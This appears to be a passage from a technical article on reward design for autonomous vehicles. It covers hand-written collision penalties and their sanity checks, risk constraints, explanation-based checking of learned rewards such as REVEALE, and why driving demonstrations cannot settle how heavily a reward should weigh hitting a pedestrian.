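The road tests included fewer than 16 miles of automated driving, too short a distance to show much about how often the car would hit a pedestrian. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the human operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops.

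Motional continued this work with *TreeIRL* (2025), which combines IRL with tree search, a method that explores branching sequences of actions. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) builds hand-chosen safety terms into the training of a learned cost. Its training penalty combines distance, collisions and leaving the road, and covers several possible futures, including unlikely but dangerous ones. A planner trained this way could slow down because a child might step off the kerb. Compared with an earlier training method, the new penalty reduced collisions on the nuScenes driving dataset from 0.12% to 0.07%. After training, the planner no longer needs the safety terms because the learned cost already reflects them, but this leaves no separate check to catch the learned cost's mistakes.

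### How large a penalty has to be

Writing the safety part by hand only helps if people write it well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards, and studied ten of them in detail. They developed eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

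| Check | What goes wrong | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a driving style instead of measuring results | 13 of 19 papers encourage styles |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores well at a crash risk people would reject | 9 of 9 rewards |
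| Loopholes | The car earns reward by behaving badly | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task | 9 of 10 papers |

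Several of these faults can affect pedestrians. A penalty for changing lanes, which one of the papers used to encourage steady driving, also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If a reward has no term for harm to animals, the car receives no penalty for that harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could split a collision penalty into separate terms for harm to people and animals, damage to objects, and repair costs.

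The risk-tolerance check compares three outcomes: completing the trip, staying parked and crashing halfway. If G is the total reward for each outcome, the reward favours driving until the chance of a crash reaches

q = (G_trip − G_parked) / (G_trip − G_crash)

Knox and colleagues converted this chance into kilometres per crash and compared it with accident statistics. None of the nine rewards they could check required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply.)

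More recent rewards can fail the same check. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the reward gives +25 for reaching the destination, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a vulnerable road user. If staying parked scores 0, the chance of hitting a pedestrian at which driving and staying parked are equally good is

25(1 − q) − 15q = 0, so q = 25/40 = 62.5%

On those two terms alone, driving on scores higher than standing still until the chance of hitting someone reaches 62.5%. The threshold for hitting a vehicle is 71.4%, so the extra penalty for pedestrians makes the reward only a little more cautious. Leaving the road also costs 15 points, so these terms give the car no reason to run off an empty road instead of hitting a person.

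The reward also has terms for speed and progress, and a penalty for jerk. A parked car scores zero on all three, but a car at its target speed earns 0.7 points at every time step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as it does in the simulator, the moving car earns 21 points in three seconds. If it then hits a pedestrian, it still has about 6 points, more than the parked car gets. This reward would therefore also fail the check on preferences.

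If the reward for arriving is 25, the penalty for a hit would have to be about 25 million to make more than one hit in a million trips unacceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing rewards in money, which would give designers a basis for choosing the numbers. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. On that scale, a trip worth $25 would justify a risk of one death in about 460,000 trips.

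Very large penalties can interfere with training. A program crashes often early in training, so it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a reasonably good driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### A separate limit on risk

Li and Okhrin use a risk score alongside the reward. They train the car to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total risk score below a limit. During training, the program gives the risk score more weight whenever the total is above the limit. The limit is a constraint, meaning that the plan must meet it however much reward is lost, but it applies to the average over many drives, not to each drive.

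For each road user, the risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, which depends on speed, mass and angle. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second changes the pedestrian's speed by about 9.5 metres per second and its own by about 0.5. The formula therefore assigns most of the harm to the pedestrian, even without a special weight for pedestrians. The cost function combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between their risks and the worst possible harm. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in this calculation, but say designers could easily give vulnerable ones more weight.

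They tested the trained cars in 75 recorded scenes from Waymo's data. With only the reward, the average risk to others was 0.398. When they subtracted the cost from the reward as a penalty, the risk fell to 0.158, and with the strictest of three limits it fell to 0.071. In one scene, the car trained only on the reward squeezed past a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the car with the limit stayed behind the cyclist.

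This is good evidence that −15 was not enough by itself, and some evidence that a limit works better than a penalty, although results varied widely between scenes. However, the test measured calculated risk, not how many people the car hit. Li and Okhrin calculated that risk using the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, whereas a real car would have to predict those paths. They leave prediction to future work.

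### Rules for hidden crossings

A hand-written rule can also determine when safety should take priority. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) used such a rule for crossings where a parked or queuing vehicle may hide a pedestrian. They wanted to add rewards to existing recordings so that a car could learn from them without practising on the road.

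A neural network first labels every pixel of the camera image with a category such as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian. The program then adds up three risk factors. A pedestrian on the road counts as high risk, and one on the pavement as low. A zebra crossing partly hidden by traffic counts as medium risk, as does a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. The two medium-risk cases let the car slow down for someone it cannot see, which a rule based only on visible pedestrians would not do.

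If the combined risk passes a threshold, the program replaces the reward for speed with a penalty that grows with the square of the speed and shrinks with distance from the pedestrian. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian also applies only above that threshold, so if the program fails to recognise the danger, there is no penalty for hitting someone. A lone dog does not contribute to any of the three risk factors.

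Asodia and colleagues tested the rewards in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three learning methods and 100 runs for each condition. In the hardest condition, a large van hid the crossing, and some of the 50 pedestrians ran or crossed unexpectedly.

| Learning method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 42% | 0% | 58% |
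| Behavioral proximal policy optimization | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The same hand-written reward produced one car that often failed to finish, one that hit someone or something in 9% of runs, and one whose behavior fell between the two. Writing the reward by hand therefore does not determine how the car will behave. These rewards also did not always give the fewest collisions. With implicit Q-learning in the same condition, a simpler method that set half of the training episodes' rewards to zero led to no collisions, though 11% of its runs ran out of time. Rewards from a vision-language model led to collisions in 6% of runs and timeouts in 17%.

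The rule did worse on real images. Asodia and colleagues applied it to 1,315 images of crossing scenes from an Audi dataset. One human annotator marked 318 of them as unsafe, and the rule classified only 28.9% of those 318 the same way. In the other 226 or so, it left the reward for speed switched on. One of these images showed a pedestrian crossing in plain view. The rule uses a few pixels below each pedestrian to determine whether the person is on the road, and Asodia and colleagues suspect that road markings under this person's feet caused the error. The rule also doesn't account for a pedestrian's direction or speed.

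The rule marked 235 images as unsafe that the annotator had marked as safe. In at least one of them, the annotator had missed a person crossing behind a road sign. With only one annotator, the comparison cannot show how many of the other disagreements were the rule's mistakes.

### Leaving the rules out

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, tested what hand-written penalties contribute to a simple driving program in CARLA. They first trained the program with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and failing to yield. They defined failing to yield as driving at 1.5 metres per second or faster within 4 metres of a pedestrian in or entering the car's path. Then they removed the penalties and recalculated what the program had learned from the same training record.

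In the training stage with a pedestrian, the original program reached its goal from 34 of 40 starting positions, and the version without penalties from only 10. From one starting position, the original stopped for the pedestrian, while the version without penalties hit the pedestrian. When Irfan and colleagues deleted the bad experiences, the program still succeeded from 32 positions, so keeping the mistakes in the record without their penalties was more harmful than deleting them. Most failures across the whole experiment involved leaving the road, so the fall from 34 to 10 is not a count of pedestrians hit. Each stage was also trained only once, with a table of values instead of a neural network.

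Critics reply that fixed rules fail when the right response depends on the situation. *TraCeS* (2025) gives the example of a wild animal on the road. Avoiding it may mean briefly leaving the lane, which a rule against time spent outside the lane would penalise. How far the car should move depends on the animal's behaviour, the car's speed and the weather, and designers cannot easily put all of this into a formula. *TraCeS* instead learns what is acceptable from people's judgements of whole drives. This objection is stronger against detailed rules about how to avoid a collision than against a simple rule against collisions.

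In one experiment, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed even the simple rule by setting the collision penalty to zero, and relied on a reward from a vision-language model. It had the lowest rate of extreme collisions of the methods compared, which the researchers take as a sign that it protected vulnerable road users best. But every method in that comparison ran without a collision penalty, so the result does not show that the learned reward is safer than a penalty.

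*SAFER* (2026) trains a network to predict collisions from crashes and other safety events recorded in a simulator, "never by any hand-written rule". The training data contain another spurious correlation. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so the network can learn to treat braking as a sign of a coming crash. A planner that relied on such a network would avoid braking just when a pedestrian needed it to stop. The designers added a constraint to the network to deal with this, and they choose by hand which kinds of event lower a trajectory's score and by how much, so people still write part of the safety rule.

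## The view that people should check the reward's reasons

*SAFER* could correct the link between braking and crashes because its designers had noticed it. Such links are easy to miss, since a reward can score every recorded scene correctly for the wrong reason. Some researchers therefore want people to examine a learned reward's reasons, meaning which features it relies on and how heavily. A person who sees that the reward gives dogs almost no weight can object before the car meets a dog on its own.

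Mahmud and colleagues, who came up with the example of the person with two dogs, built REVEALE (reward verification and learning using explanations) on this idea. The method needs no new recordings because people check the reward's reasons in scenes from the existing ones.

### How REVEALE works

The program starts with ranked trajectories and finds the reward that best fits the rankings. It then takes a recorded scene, chosen at random or by a human tester, and shows the reward's score for that scene and the amount each feature contributed. The tester approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the program draws another reward that is plausible given the rankings and shows its explanation of the same scene. The tester picks the explanation closer to the right reasoning, or asks for more alternatives if the two are hard to tell apart. The program updates the reward and repeats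 the tests until the reward passes them all.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives a sample explanation for a car approaching a person with dogs. The reward is −0.1, and the contributions are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for the presence of an object.

Suppose these numbers are shares of the penalty for not stopping. If the pedestrian is absent, the pedestrian's share and the share for the pedestrian and dog together disappear. That leaves 0.15 for the dog and 0.1 because a dog is also an object, so the car faces only a quarter of the penalty. If the pedestrian is alone, the car faces 0.35 of it. The tester can work this out from a familiar scene, without listing every unusual scene in advance.

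If the tester prefers another explanation, the program rules out every reward whose explanation is more similar to the rejected one than to the preferred one. For weighted sums, it measures similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The table applies this rule to the sample explanation and three invented ones.

| Explanation | Person | Dogs | Both together | Object | Similarity to rejected | Similarity to preferred |
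|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (the sample) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preferred | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Candidate the program rules out | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Candidate the program keeps | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

In symbols, the program's belief in a reward R is

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R)

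where D is the set of ranked trajectories and C is the feedback on explanations. P(C | R) is zero if R conflicts with any piece of feedback, and the same constant for every other reward. Among the rewards that remain, the trajectory rankings and the prior decide as before. If the reward is a neural network, the program uses a graded penalty in training instead of ruling rewards out completely.

The four rewards in the example with the dogs reach the same scores in different ways, so a ranking of explanations can separate them but a ranking of drives cannot.

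### Gradients, LIME and saliency maps

Mahmud and colleagues compared three ways of calculating a feature's contribution. One is the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as the feature increases slightly. When the reward is a weighted sum, each feature's gradient is its weight, which is the same in every scene.

LIME is an established method that makes many small variations of a scene, calculates the reward for each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The fitted weights are the explanation. If the reward is already a weighted sum, these weights are the same as the gradient.

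A saliency map is the gradient without its plus or minus signs. Engineers often use saliency maps on images to highlight the pixels that matter most. Because the signs are missing, a tester can see that dogs matter but not whether the car is rewarded for avoiding them or for driving at them.

For example, suppose a reward gives −3 for hitting a person, −2 for hitting a dog and a further −4 for hitting both together. A second reward is the same except that it gives +2 for hitting a dog. Driving into the pair scores −9 under the first reward and −5 under the second, so both rank stopping above driving on. Both also have the same saliency map, with values of 3, 2 and 4. But the second car gains 2 points by hitting a lone dog, and the tester has no way to see this.

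Mahmud and colleagues prove that a perfect saliency explanation of a reward with d weights can leave as many as 2^d possible rewards, one for each combination of signs. With five weights, that is up to 32 possible rewards, whereas a perfect gradient explanation leaves only one.

The second result is less useful than it sounds, because a perfect gradient explanation of a weighted sum is the list of correct weights. A tester who could provide that list could write the reward by hand instead of having the program learn it. Mahmud and colleagues call this an ideal setting and consider rankings of explanations more realistic.

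### How many rankings a tester must give

Each ranking of two random gradient explanations removes, on average, half of the rewards that are still possible. After k rankings, 1/2^k of them remain. To remove x% of the ambiguity in expectation, it is therefore enough to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99%, this is log₂(100), or about 6.6, so seven rankings are enough. Ten would remove 99.9%.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum with weights of limited size, that the tester and the program measure similarity in the same way, and that the tester makes no mistakes. It also treats the explanations as random lists of numbers, an assumption that Mahmud and colleagues warn may not hold in practice. The program draws its alternatives from rewards that fit the same trajectories, so they are likely to resemble one another.

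Removing 99% of the ambiguity can also leave a lot of doubt about any single weight, because ambiguity here means volume in a space with one dimension per weight. With five weights, a region 40% as wide as the original in every direction has only about 1% of its volume (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but the weight on dogs could still vary widely within it. In the experiments, accuracy reached its maximum with 64 ranked pairs of explanations for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

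### Five small tests

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five simple simulated problems, each with a gap or a spurious correlation in the training data.

| Problem | What the training data hide | Form of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dog Walk | Whether to stop for a dog without a person | Weighted sum |
| WaterWorld | Whether to avoid water or the places where it lay in training | Weighted sum |
| LavaLand | That lava is dangerous, because none appears | Weighted sum |
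| AVNav (choosing a driving route) | Whether good mobile reception is desirable, because roads with it also have more accidents | Neural network |
| CoinRush | Whether to recognise coins and enemies by type or by colour | Neural network |

Each experiment ran 60 times, each time with a different random seed and a newly generated dataset. Existing methods that learn only from ranked trajectories served as the baseline.

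They first gave the baseline more data, from 2 up to 2,048 ranked trajectories. Its accuracy at ranking new trajectories stopped rising after 128 trajectories for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks. The extra trajectories came from the same source and contained no new kinds of scene. Every method was almost perfectly accurate on the trajectories it had learned from, so a developer who tested only on familiar scenes would have found nothing wrong.

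For Dog Walk, they then combined 128 ranked trajectories with 64 ranked pairs of explanations and let the simulated car drive with the resulting reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | −4.19 | −6.8 |
| With gradient explanations | −2.01 | −2.1 |
| With LIME explanations | −2.01 | −2.1 |
| With saliency maps | −15.6 | −23.0 |
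| The true reward | −2.00 | not given |

Gradient explanations closed almost all of the gap between the baseline and the true reward. Saliency maps made the car perform much worse than it did without explanations, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to the maps' missing sign. An earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE* by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, used slightly different features and found the same order. The baseline scored −6.10, gradients scored −2.60, the best possible score, and saliency maps scored −13.5.

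Even with ranked gradient or LIME explanations, the car entered risky states, such as those with a person or a dog, 11% of the time, though its average score was only 0.01 below the optimum. These results are hard to reconcile because each such encounter is supposed to carry a large penalty. Perhaps even a car with the true reward could not avoid some encounters.

The improvement was smaller in AVNav, the route-choice problem, where the reward is a neural network. The baseline scored −6.20, ranked gradient explanations −4.41, ranked LIME explanations −5.07 and the true reward −3.58. Gradient explanations closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the true reward.

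Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. One row of the Dog Walk table alone would have needed 3,840 rankings (64 for each of 60 seeds), so the feedback almost certainly came from a program that knew the true reward. The results show what perfect feedback can achieve, but not whether people can give it.

The comparison also favours REVEALE because its feedback contained information about the true reward that the baseline never received. If the baseline had received 64 rankings of simulated drives past lone dogs, it might have improved just as much. REVEALE's advantage is that nobody has to think of the lone-dog scenario and simulate it beforehand.

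### What the method needs from designers and testers

However, someone has to make "dog" a feature. Dog Walk describes each state by the car's location and by whether the state contains a person, a dog, both together or a harmless object. With such a list of features, the method can handle things missing from the recordings. Lava never appeared in LavaLand's training data, but the gradient still included a weight for lava, and testers' corrections raised the score from −7.72 to the optimum of −2.50. A car company could likewise check a weight for deer without having filmed one.

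If the reward's list of features has no entry for deer, the explanation cannot include deer. Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway driver, for example, had no pedestrian feature. A tester might notice that pedestrians were missing from its explanations, but choosing between explanations would not add a pedestrian feature to the reward.

Dog Walk also includes a feature for a person and a dog together, which matters more than it may seem. Suppose the reward is a neural network whose only inputs are p, which is 1 if a person is present and 0 otherwise, and d, the equivalent for a dog. The reward R = −pd penalises driving on when both are present, but not when only one is. The intended reward, R = −(p + d − pd), penalises driving on when either or both are present.

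| | Penalty only for both together | Penalty for either |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the dog, with both present | −1 | 0 |
| LIME's weight for the dog, counting all four combinations equally | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score for driving at a lone dog | 0 | −1 |

When the person is already there, adding or removing the dog does not change the intended reward, so that reward's gradient for the dog is zero. A tester looking for a reward that accounts for dogs would choose the wrong explanation. With LIME, the two rewards would look the same. Adding a feature for the combination of person and dog solves this, but only if someone thinks of that combination.

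Testers can also make mistakes. When the reward is a weighted sum, REVEALE gives zero probability to any candidate that conflicts with even one ranking. A tester who is right 99% of the time has about a 53% chance of getting all 64 rankings right, and one who is right 95% of the time has about a 4% chance. Misranking two nearly identical explanations may do little harm, but a serious mistake can exclude every reward close to the intended one. For neural networks, REVEALE uses a graded penalty, so correct rankings can outweigh a wrong one.

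In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues plan to address some of these problems with explanations in ordinary language, which people may find easier to judge than lists of numbers, and with guarantees that allow for different assumptions about the tester's accuracy. They also suggest that an automated function could replace the human tester. This would save labour, but the function would have to encode which reasons are right.

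### Judging behaviour instead of reasons

People can also judge what the car does. In a simulator, for instance, a participant can control a pedestrian, cross in front of the car and rate how safe its speed, position and steering felt. Designers can then use the ratings to adjust the reward's terms for each. The ratings add the pedestrian's view, which recordings of drivers lack. But they are noisy, and a participant may rate the speed poorly because the car drifted off its path.

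A related approach explains the reward by comparing behaviours. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show a person what the car did, something else it could have done from the same starting point, and the reward for each. In their example, driving straight earns 4 points and swerving towards the other lane earns 2. The person can guess that the reward discourages swerving, even if the reward is a neural network whose weights people can't interpret.

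Their program searches for informative pairs of trajectories, favouring pairs that are short and similar but differ widely in reward, and that start where the choice of action matters. They tested it in a grid representing a burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A small neural network, used in place of a human user, learned from 800 pairs described by 46 hand-made features and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60 at most, where 1 would be perfect. Randomly chosen pairs were much less informative. Wehner and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show that people would learn from the pairs, and that they tested only one learned reward in one environment.

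This approach would have trouble telling the four rewards apart in the case of the lone dog. The two trajectories start from the same state and differ only in the car's actions, so the program never removes the person from the scene, and the user would see the same comparison under all four. Only a simulation that already contained a lone dog could reveal the difference.

People can also explain their own judgements. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two simulated drives and give their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 answers for an off-road robot steering around fixed obstacles. They then added the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written one. Some versions also used regularisation, a training penalty on rewards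 that are very large or change abruptly. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its driving in blind comparisons.

| What the reward learned from | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Preferred at 0.1 | Preferred at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
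| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons helped when the program otherwise had only choices to learn from. Regularisation helped at least as much and required no extra work from people. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. It increased the distance from obstacles at both weights, and that extra distance may matter more near pedestrians than it did here.

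The stated reasons may have limited effect on the reward because the network predicts the two with separate outputs, which share only the earlier part of the network. The network could therefore learn to predict "safe clearance" correctly while giving clearance little weight in the reward. In REVEALE, the program calculates the explanation from the reward itself, so correcting the explanation requires changing the reward.

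### Asking people about one feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the program identify features whose importance is unclear by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If people always keep the same distance from an object, they probably care about that distance. If the distance varies widely, they may not care, or they may have been concentrating on something else. The program then generates a request that names the uncertain feature and calls for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

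In a test of the request, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug across a table. The arm had to keep away from people and a laptop, stay close to the table and hold the mug upright. In one task, the neglected feature was the distance to a person. Participants gave new demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, or after hearing which feature was uncertain.

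Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test movements. The reward got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people only watched the robot. People who had only watched often misidentified the neglected feature, which supports the case for showing reasons as well as behaviour.

Much of the gain, however, came from how the program used the new demonstrations. It gave more influence to whichever feature people had been asked to consider. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The participants always heard the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the program could find it. Simulations did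 test that, and the program's choices generally did better than random ones.

The program would probably not ask about the lone dog. If drivers always stop at a similar distance from a person with a dog, their distances to the person and to the dog both vary little, and the program would infer that drivers had attended to both. Merker and colleagues also used a language model to decide which features were relevant to the task. Its instructions were to keep a feature only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome". The model might therefore discard the dog feature on a road where dogs are rare.

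### Explanations in more realistic driving

Research closer to real traffic has so far tested only parts of this approach. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, used recordings of real vehicles. For each decision, they estimated the weight the driver gave to keeping a safe distance, going faster or slower, staying in lane and avoiding a collision. Their method combines these weights with a simulation of what would have happened otherwise, and can produce an explanation such as that one car slowed because another overtook and the slowing car's driver gave priority to safety. They measured the method's accuracy on 115 scenes from German highways, which had no pedestrians, and did not use the explanations to correct a reward.

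Irfan and colleagues explained a simulated car's decisions by the mistakes it had made in training. At one junction, the car braked and steered left because it had once gone straight and driven off the road. When they deleted that experience, the car chose to go straight. They found similar explanations for 46 of 47 decisions, usually involving one bad experience. A developer could use this method to check whether the car stops at a crossing because it once hit a pedestrian or for an unrelated reason. But most of the decisions they explained concerned staying on the road. They could also calculate the effect of each deletion exactly only because the car learned with a table of values.

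Large neural networks do not allow such exact calculations, and simpler explanations of them can be wrong. *reward-lens* (2026) tested explanations of two reward models for language models. These explanations credit each part of the network with a share of the score, much as REVEALE credits each feature. The shares did not predict how much the score changed when the researchers intervened on the parts. If the same is true of reward models that score driving from camera images, a tester could approve an explanation that credits a dog with a large share of the score even though removing the dog would barely change it.

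## Whether demonstrations can settle how bad hitting someone is

People who want to learn the whole reward from data disagree first with those who want to write its safety part by hand about the size of the penalty for hitting someone. Engineers choose good drivers as examples, and good drivers almost never hit anyone, so the demonstrations contain many scenes in which a driver gave up time to avoid a collision and practically none in which a driver accepted a collision to save time. The learner can infer from these scenes that hitting someone is worse than braking, but not whether it is twice as bad or a million times as bad, because a driver would brake either way.

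### A weight that depends on the number of encounters

Suppose that in every recorded scene the driver can either brake, which costs 1 for the delay, or drive on and hit someone, which costs c. Every driver brakes. Under the maximum entropy formula, the probability of braking is

P(brake) = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(1−c))

A larger c always makes braking more probable, which improves the fit, so no finite value fits best. A program that starts at 0 and raises c at each step by the predicted probability of a hit would reach about 7.9 after a thousand steps and 14.8 after a million, so the answer would depend on when the engineer stopped it.

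This happens whenever some set of weights explains every choice in the data. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), contains the general theorem, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates. The weights grow forever, but the proportions between them approach those with the widest margin. These proportions make the smallest lead of the driver's choice over the alternative, across all scenes, as large as weights of a given overall size allow.

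The ratios between learned penalties reveal little about harm either. Suppose the program also learns a penalty a for delay, from empty roads where drivers keep going, and a penalty b for hitting someone, from crossings where they brake. The driver's choice then scores better than the alternative by a on the empty road and by b − a at the crossing. If the program maximizes the smaller of these margins for a given a² + b², it sets b = 2a. Even with unlimited flawless driving to learn from, it would rate hitting a person as exactly twice as bad as a delay.

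Engineers usually stop the growth with a penalty on large weights, as in the highway study that fixed its collision weight at −10. If the delay again costs 1, the penalty is c²/2 and the data contain N encounters, the best c makes −N ln(1 + e^(1−c)) − c²/2 as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c(1 + e^(c−1)) = N

| Encounters | Learned cost c | Predicted chance that a driver brakes | Chance of a hit below which the car drives on |
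|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | drives on even if a hit is certain |
| 1 | 0.60 | 40% | drives on even if a hit is certain |
| 3 | 1.29 | 57% | 78% |
| 10 | 2.24 | 78% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 6.09 | 99.4% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.3 | 99.999% | 8% |

The learned cost depends on the number of encounters and the strength of the penalty, not on the harm done. If drivers had braked 1,000 times for plastic bags, hitting a bag would also have a learned cost of 6.09. If the recordings contained 1,000 pedestrians on foot and ten in wheelchairs, and each group had its own feature, the learned cost of hitting a wheelchair user would be about a third of that for a pedestrian on foot, even though drivers braked for everyone in both groups.

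Supporters of learning from data can fairly reply that a planner that picks the option with the best score only needs to rank the options correctly. It brakes once c exceeds 1, which takes three encounters (after two, c is exactly 1 and the options tie). So if a road user has its own feature, a few examples are enough to make the car stop for it when a hit is certain and the penalty for delay is 1.

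The size of c matters when the car is unsure whether it will hit someone. If the chance is p, the expected penalty for driving on is p × c, so the car drives on whenever p is below 1/c. The last column of the table gives this threshold. After a million encounters in which every driver braked, the car would still accept a 7% chance of hitting someone to avoid a short delay. Lowering the threshold to 1% requires a c of 100, which by the formula above would take about 10⁴⁵ encounters.

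A number from outside the recordings can better measure how bad hitting someone is. On the money scale that Knox and colleagues suggest, a death valued at $11.6 million is 232 million times as bad as a delay valued at five cents. No amount of braking in the example would produce a ratio that large.

### Two features that always occur together

Everything so far assumes that the road user has its own feature and appears alone in the recordings. Suppose instead that drivers brake for a person with a dog in 13 scenes, and the reward has one feature for the person and one for the dog. In these scenes, the reward lost by driving on is the sum of the two weights. With the same kind of penalty, the sum is about 3, and weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all fit equally well.

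The penalty on large weights selects the even split, because 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 while 3² + 0² is 9. If a lone dog then stands in the road and waiting for it would lower the reward by 2, the car drives on, because hitting the dog lowers the reward by only 1.5. The car would have stopped for the person and the dog together, because hitting both would lower the reward by 3.

More footage of the pair would help here. After 1,000 such scenes, the sum is about 6.7, and the dog's half, 3.35, is enough to make the car wait. But the dog gets half only because the penalty divides the sum that way, and small technical choices change the division. Suppose the perception software outputs 1 for people and 0.5 for dogs because it detects dogs with less confidence. The same penalty then gives the dog a fifth of the total. If the sum is 3, a lone dog would count for 0.6, and the car would not even stop when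 the delay counts for 1.

### What behaviour can identify

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already described reward ambiguity as a central problem of the field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits the data, since it makes every way of driving equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives by the widest gap. In the braking example the gap is c − 1, which grows with c, so this rule would set c to whatever upper limit the engineer had chosen.

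A reward is partially identifiable when behaviour narrows it down without determining it. How far behaviour narrows it down depends on the behavioural model, which is the learner's assumption about how people act on what they want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out for the models that most IRL programs use.

If the learner assumes that drivers always choose the best option, every c above 1 produces the same braking, so the braking can't show which value is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivially small problems, optimal behaviour reveals which plans are best but generally not how the others rank. A car needs that ranking when the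 best plan is unavailable, for example when it can no longer stop and has to choose between hitting a dog and hitting a parked car.

If the learner assumes that drivers are noisily rational, meaning that they choose worse options less often the worse they are, the occasional bad choice carries information. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited data of this kind reveal the ranking of all plans, provided that people really behave this way and that the car uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In the braking example, if drivers hit someone in a share p of encounters, then

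c = 1 + ln((1 − p) / p)

If drivers hit someone once in a million encounters, c is 14.8. But a car with that weight would accept up to a 6.8% chance of hitting someone, compared with the drivers' actual rate of 0.0001%. The formula treats each collision as a choice the driver made because it was only somewhat worse than braking. Real drivers mostly hit people because they failed to see them or misjudged the distance, and the frequency of such errors does not measure how much drivers mind hitting someone.

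Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can also lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a car passes a child on the kerb, with a 1% chance of hitting the child. A reward of −100 for a hit and 0 for getting past safely gives passing an average reward of −1. So does a reward of +98 for a hit and −2 for getting past safely, because 0.01 × 98 − 0.99 × 2 = −1. A driver who cares only about the average drives the same way under both. On a street where the chance of a hit is 10%, the averages become −10 and +8, and a car with the +98 reward would look for children to pass.

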